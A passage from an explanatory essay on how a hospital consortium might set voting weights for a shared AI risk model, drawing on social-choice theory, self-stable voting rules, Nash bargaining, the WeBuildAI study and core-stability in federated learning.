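This kind of review can matter more than a formula, because a reviewer who rejects an update gives it a weight of zero, whatever share the member was supposed to have. Suppose C returns an update that makes the model more willing to call a nurse, and reviewers from A and D reject it because it causes more false alarms. They may call this quality control, but by C's standard the update was an improvement. The planned record would at least let C show whose updates the reviewers keep rejecting. The project could also require reviewers to separate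 technical faults, such as corrupted data, from objections to what an update teaches the model to value.

Local derivatives make these disputes less important, since a member that dislikes the base can change its own copy. But members may keep more of the base's values than they realise, and retraining takes engineers and computing power. If only A and D had enough of both, B, C and E would have to use the base unchanged. There would then be a case for giving those three more weight than A and D in choosing the base's values.

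## Who decides the weights, and when members would leave

The hospitals could settle the weights by a vote, but that vote would need weights too. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2000) quotes their question about any rule for choosing a constitution, "How is the rule itself chosen?" Choosing that rule requires another rule, and so on without end.

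Suppose the hospitals in the five-hospital example vote on four weighting schemes, and each prefers the scheme whose mean *x* is closest to its own. A and D favour data-volume weights, which give 7. B favours population weights, which give 10, and C and E favour equal votes, which give 12. Expertise weights, which give 8.3, are no hospital's first choice. The table shows which scheme beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

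| Weights used for the vote on schemes | Winning scheme | Resulting *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Data volume | Data volume | 7 |
| Expertise | Data volume | 7 |
| Population | Population | 10 |
| Equal institutional | Population | 10 |

If the hospitals start with equal votes, they vote to abolish equal voting. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* treats this as an inconsistency, because such a rule "rejects itself according to its own rationale". But hospitals whose votes are weighted by data volume vote to keep those weights, and the same is true of population weights, so consistency can't decide between the two.

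### Choosing without knowing who you are

One way to stop the regress is to ask what weights people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which position they would occupy. Rawls and Harsanyi both reasoned this way. To apply this, the hospitals have to specify which positions someone behind the veil might end up in.

Suppose dissatisfaction is the square of the gap between the shared *x* and one's own, and someone behind the veil has a probability qᵢ of ending up at hospital *i*. Their expected dissatisfaction is

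Σ qᵢ(x − xᵢ)²,

which is smallest at x = Σ qᵢxᵢ. That is the weighted mean, with the probabilities as the weights. Choosing the probabilities is therefore the same as choosing the weights.

Someone equally likely to be any of the million people would have a 30% chance of being at A and a 45% chance of being at B, so they would choose population weights, which give an *x* of 10. Someone equally likely to be any of the five institutions would choose equal votes, which give 12, and someone equally likely to be any patient the model monitors would choose 7.9. An extremely cautious person would ignore the probabilities and protect whoever ends up worst off, which leads to the midpoint of 12 and to adaptive weighting.

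The veil doesn't settle the dispute over weights, because institutions would still disagree about whether to imagine being a random person or a random institution. The reason to imagine being a person is that people bear the harm. That is the earlier argument for population weighting, and anyone who accepts it doesn't need the veil. A hospital that thinks each institution's legal duty earns it an equal say would reject a lottery over people for the same reason it rejects population weights.

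Hospitals may disagree about the weights even if they agree to imagine themselves as individual people. *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* examines representatives who each cast one vote for everyone in their group. If people in the same group have unrelated interests, weights proportional to the square root of population are best both for raising total welfare and for equalising welfare between people. If everyone in a group wants the same thing, the two aims conflict. Maximising total welfare then requires weights proportional to population, while equality requires equal weights, because everyone at a hospital wins or loses together and only equal votes give people at B and D the same chance of winning.

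The hospitals might instead know their own size but not what future votes will be about. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) assumes that people behind a veil of ignorance want power. Hospitals that wanted power would each ask for as much weight as possible, so the veil would not help them agree.

### Rules that survive their own vote

The hospitals do know who they are, so they may vote to replace the rule they start with. Barberà and Jackson ask which rules would survive. They consider voters with one vote each and a rule that requires *s* votes for any change. The rule is *self-stable* if, for every alternative rule, fewer than *s* voters prefer the alternative. The voters don't yet know which changes others will propose, but each knows its own probability of supporting one.

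Suppose a group has ten members. Four are cautious and each support a typical change 1% of the time, while six are eager and each support it 99% of the time. The eager members want changes to require at least four votes. If exactly three members support a change, they are almost certainly all eager, so any given eager member has slightly less than a one-half chance of being among them and would rather the change failed. If exactly four support it, that chance rises to nearly two-thirds. By similar reasoning, the cautious members want changes to require at least eight votes.

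Simple majority rule, which requires six votes, isn't self-stable here because the six eager members would use it to lower the requirement to four. The four cautious members could then use the new rule to raise the requirement again. Only rules requiring seven or eight votes are self-stable.

Sometimes members would vote to replace any rule they start with. In another of their examples, three of five members each support a typical change half the time, the fourth supports it three-eighths of the time, and the fifth three-sixteenths. The first three want a change to require two votes, the fourth wants three and the fifth wants four. If the rule is three votes, the first three members would lower it to two, and the other two would then have enough votes to raise it back to three. Everyone would raise a rule of one or lower a rule of five, and four members would lower a rule of four.

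Barberà and Jackson show that a separate rule for amendments solves this problem. A system that makes ordinary decisions by simple majority but requires unanimity to change that rule is always self-stable. An amendment rule that is easier to meet than the ordinary rule makes the ordinary rule less stable. For example, California required two-thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change the requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%.

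Weighted votes are even less stable, because a winning group can vote to take power from everyone else. Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, found that only a few weighted rules, of a very particular form, are self-stable. Suppose five hospitals have equal votes, and each is equally likely to support or oppose a future proposal, independently of the others. Each hospital gets its way about 69% of the time. If three of them vote to exclude the other two, each of the three gets its way 75% of the time.

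Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, identifies the weighted majority rules that members would not vote to replace, whatever they jointly expect about future votes, assuming indifferent members vote to keep the existing rule. A rule survives exactly when every group that can win only with all its members has at most two members. Population weights fail because A, C, D and E can win together but not if any of them drops out. Data-volume weights pass because A can win alone, so the rule changes only if A votes to give up control. Gafni also proves that only dictatorship survives in a setting where votes are coin tosses and indifferent members may not support the existing rule.

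A rule's stability is therefore no evidence that it is fair, and Barberà and Jackson say they aren't trying to show which constitutions are better. These results also assume that members don't look ahead. The three hospitals that exclude the other two might hesitate if they expected two of the three to exclude the third later. Gafni separately analyses voters who do look ahead.

Gafni also doubts that a strict amendment rule offers much protection. A majority that controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers can make the rule ineffective in practice. In the hospitals' case, a majority that couldn't change the weights might still appoint the engineers who choose the normalisation and the draft answers for comparison, and both choices also affect each member's influence.

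### Asking the participants

A consortium can also ask the people involved what the weights should be. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to nonprofit organisations. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly, but favouring needier places could mean longer drives.

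Staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors took part over a year. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients to train a model of their own views. Most also wrote explicit scoring rules, then chose either the trained model or the rules, depending on which represented them better. For every donation, the 23 models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

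The researchers then asked participants how much voting power each group should have and used the average of their answers. They divided each group's votes equally among its models.

| Group | Share of the votes | Models | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2% |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8% |

*WeBuildAI* reports that all participants but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles. Thirteen of 15 gave staff the most weight because of their expertise, since staff run the service and know all of it. Staff would have had 13% of the weight if every model had counted equally. Fourteen participants put donors last or tied for last, and the donors agreed, since their involvement ends once the food leaves their doors.

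Participants generally considered the result fair and said that including several groups increased their trust in the charity. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, though she still called the algorithm fair. Almost everyone was glad that a staff member would make the final choice from the algorithm's recommendations. Making that choice gives staff more influence than their 46% weight alone would.

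In a simulation on 1,760 past donations, the algorithm sent food to poorer areas than the staff had, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% against 18.3%, and the median trip was shorter, at 5.5 miles against 6.15. But the researchers compared the algorithm only with the staff's past choices and with random ones, so the test can't show whether giving staff 46% of the weight worked better than another split.

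The regress stopped in this project because the researchers made two choices. They took a plain average, which gave each participant an equal say in setting the weights, and they decided who could participate. They recruited volunteers from the charity's contact list and left out the people who eat the food, on the grounds that those people had no experience of how the service works and the charity didn't have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. A consortium that let hospital managers set the weights on behalf of patients would be doing much the same.

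The hospitals would probably be less modest than the donors. If each named its favourite of the four schemes and they averaged the answers, A would get 38%, B 25%, D 13%, and C and E 12% each, for an *x* of 9.6. But if each hospital claimed all the weight for itself, each would get 20%, which is the equal institutional weighting they had already chosen by agreeing to take a plain average. They could ask each hospital to divide the weight among the other four, but A could still favour D because D's *x* is close to its own.

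### Bargaining over the weights

Unanimity doesn't need weights, because a proposal that everyone supports passes whatever the weights are. A founding agreement that all five hospitals have to sign would therefore end the regress of needing weights to decide the weights. Buchanan and Tullock also focused on full consent. But a hospital will sign only if the terms are better than its alternatives, so the weights would depend on bargaining.

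Economists often model this with the weighted Nash solution, which picks the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ.

Here uᵢ is member *i*'s utility under the agreement, dᵢ is its utility if the talks fail, and wᵢ is its bargaining weight. Equal weights give John Nash's original solution, as *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) explains.

Suppose A and C negotiate alone over an *x* between 4 and 20. A's utility is 20 − *x* and C's is *x* − 4, and both get zero if they don't agree. With equal weights, the solution is *x* = 12, which maximizes the product (20 − *x*)(*x* − 4). If A has three-quarters of the weight, the solution is *x* = 8.

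In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) proved that the unequal solutions to two-party bargaining are exactly those that come from equal bargaining among copies of the parties. For example, if three hospitals identical to A negotiate with one C, all with equal weight, the product is (20 − x)³(x − 4), which is also largest at 8. A serves 300,000 people and C serves 100,000, so if every person bargained separately, with the same preferences as their hospital, A's side would have three-quarters of the weight.

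The theorem converts a count of parties into weights, but it doesn't determine what counts as a party. If each institution is a party, A and C have equal weights, but if each preference judgement were a party, A would have twelve-thirteenths of the weight.

### Outside options

A member can also do well in bargaining because it has a good alternative to joining. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020), a paper on patent licences, separates this alternative, which enters the formula through *d*, from the bargaining weight *w*, which reflects tactics and other sources of strength. Economists usually treat *w* as a measure of power, as *Rational Bargaining* (2026) does, so the formula can help predict an agreement without showing that it is fair.

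Suppose A could train its own model and get a utility of 8, as much as it would get from a shared *x* of 12, while C still has no alternative. With equal bargaining weights, the product is now (12 − *x*)(*x* − 4), which is largest at *x* = 8. A's outside option moves the result as far as tripling A's population would.

A's claim to this concession rests on the idea that nobody should lose by joining. An *x* of 12 is enough to meet that condition, because A does as well there as it would alone, and anything slightly lower would give A a reason to stay. The rest of the drop to 8 comes from A's bargaining strength, which probably reflects its wealth and has nothing to do with how bad a missed case is. Rewarding that strength would also encourage hospitals to build private models just to threaten to leave.

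A member with a strong outside option therefore gets extra weight, but it deserves only enough extra to avoid losing by joining. The other hospitals could offer A something other than control in return for joining, as they could for contributed data.

Macé and Treibich, in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, find that weights proportional to stakes are efficient when participation is guaranteed. When groups can refuse to join, the best rule gives extra weight to those with the least incentive to cooperate. If the groups differ only in population, this supports a minimum level of representation for the smaller ones. So the member closest to leaving may be C, which loses most votes under population weights, rather than A, which has a private model.

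Bargaining continues after the members sign. *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2008) studies committees that seek general agreement "in the shadow of the voting rule", where any winning group can impose a decision if the talks fail. Under data-volume weights, A could impose an *x* of 4, and every member would know this during the talks.

### When a group would leave together

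Several members may be able to leave together even if none can afford to leave alone. Game theorists say that an arrangement is in the *core* if no group could do better by itself. Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, adapted this idea to shared models. They call a model core-stable if there is no group S and no other model θ′ for which

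(|S|/n) × uᵢ(θ′) ≥ uᵢ(θ)

for every member of the group, with at least one of them strictly better off by this measure. Here θ is the shared model, |S| is the size of the group and *n* is the total membership.

Belgoumri and colleagues point out that the factor |S|/n makes this definition weaker than the classical core. Two hospitals out of five have a valid complaint only if another model would make both at least 2.5 times as well off. A single hospital would have to become more than five times as well off, so the definition guarantees each hospital only a fifth of its best possible utility. Some discount of this kind is unavoidable, because if five members each want something completely different and have to divide one unit of influence, at least one gets a fifth or less.

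In the APPA example, a hospital scores 1 when the shared *x* equals its own, and loses 0.05 for every false alarm between the two. C and E therefore each score 0.35 at the data-volume mean of 7. If they left and used their own *x* of 20, they would each score 1, 2.9 times as much, so 7 isn't core-stable. At 8 they each score 0.4, and leaving would give them only 2.5 times as much, which is just too little for a complaint. The equally weighted mean of 12 is core-stable.

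Ray Chaudhury and colleagues find a core-stable model by maximising the product of the members' utilities, which is the Nash solution with every *d* set to zero. They prove that at the maximum, for any other model,

Σ uᵢ(θ′)/uᵢ(θ) ≤ n.

If a group had a valid complaint, each of its |*S*| members would have a ratio of at least *n*/|*S*|, and at least one member's would be higher. Those ratios alone would sum to more than *n*, which is impossible. For the five hospitals, this method gives an *x* of about 10.5.

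The proof requires concave utilities, which roughly means that gains diminish as a model approaches what a member wants. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition. For neural networks, the paper proves only that no group would gain by a somewhat larger factor from a model close to the current one.

One experiment divided a set of images among three members, who were pooling evidence rather than values. Ordinary federated averaging gave them utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46. The new method gave them 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32, a large gain for the worst-served member and small losses for the other two.

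The method also works better than a worst-case rule when no model fits one member's data well. Suppose one model gives two members a loss of 1 each and a third member a loss of 1,000, while another gives them losses of 10, 10 and 900. A worst-case rule and a plain average both favor the second model. But if a loss of 10 is nearly the worst that could happen to the first two members, the second model takes away almost all their utility to reduce the third member's loss by a tenth, and they would have a valid complaint.

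Multiplying one member's utility by ten doesn't change which models are core-stable, so the hospitals need a meaningful zero but not a common unit. If everyone's score were 1 higher, C would have 1.35 at an *x* of 7 and could get at most 2, so it would no longer have a complaint.

Core stability can't settle the weights either, because the factor |S|/n already treats members as equals. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues define a weighted version that replaces this factor with the group's share of the total weight, and they suggest data volume as one possible basis for the weights. C and E have only 10% of the data weight, so they would have a complaint only if they could become ten times as well off, and 7 would become core-stable.

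Real hospitals will compare everything they would gain by leaving with everything they would lose, rather than wait for a 2.5-fold gain. C and E could have an *x* of 20 if they left, but they would have far fewer records for predicting which patients deteriorate. As in the earlier two-hospital error calculation, whether leaving is worthwhile depends on how strongly the members disagree. To learn who is likely to leave, a consortium should test the models that plausible breakaway groups could train, including pairs such as C and E.

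### Dividing the decisions

The hospitals will have less to bargain over if they use separate weights for separate questions. They could weight forecasts by tested accuracy and *x* by the number of people affected. The patient whose risk came out at 12.7% in the section on expertise would then trigger an alert, because population weights put the threshold at 9.1%. D would have the most influence over the risk estimate but no extra influence over how many false alarms are acceptable.

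Somebody has to decide which questions are factual, and members have an incentive to mislabel them. D could present its view of an acceptable number of false alarms as a finding about "alarm fatigue", which would move the question to a vote where D has 42% of the weight. The hospitals can test a question by asking whether they would still disagree if they all had the same evidence. If they would, the question is at least partly about values. When a question mixes facts and values, they can first estimate the facts, such as how many true alerts nurses miss after a run of false ones, and then vote on what to do about them.

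Vetoes suit a few matters on which doing nothing is acceptable, such as using the shared records for a new purpose. They don't suit *x*, because a member with a veto over changes could keep it at its starting value. Members can also use vetoes to bargain over other matters. For example, C might block a harmless software update until the others raised *x*. Restricting vetoes to a short, closed list of subjects limits this kind of bargaining.

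Macé and Treibich find that vetoes may be necessary when nobody can enforce the group's decisions. A hospital that can switch off the alerts on its own wards can already refuse to follow a decision. A formal veto lets it object before the others build something it won't use.

Local versions can remove a dispute. Giving each site its own threshold would remove the one over *x*, and local derivatives like those planned for Project Tapestry could settle some disputes over a language model. Before arguing about weights, a consortium should therefore ask whether it needs a common answer.

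Even then, the hospitals would have to make some decisions together. All five would use the same risk score, so they would have to agree on what counts as deterioration, which records to train the score on, and which groups of patients it must work for. They would need common security rules, because a leak at one hospital could expose the others' work. They might also need a common standard for patients who move between hospitals. If C's low threshold sends more patients to A's intensive care unit, C's choice affects A's patients too.

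The hospitals also need common decisions on membership, budgets, how to change the weights, and the terms for leaving. A hospital that can keep a copy of the model when it leaves has more bargaining power, because it has a better alternative to staying. If departing hospitals have to give up the model, a small one that has replaced its old warning system may be unable to leave. These terms would be easiest to agree on at the start, before any hospital knows whether it will want to leave.
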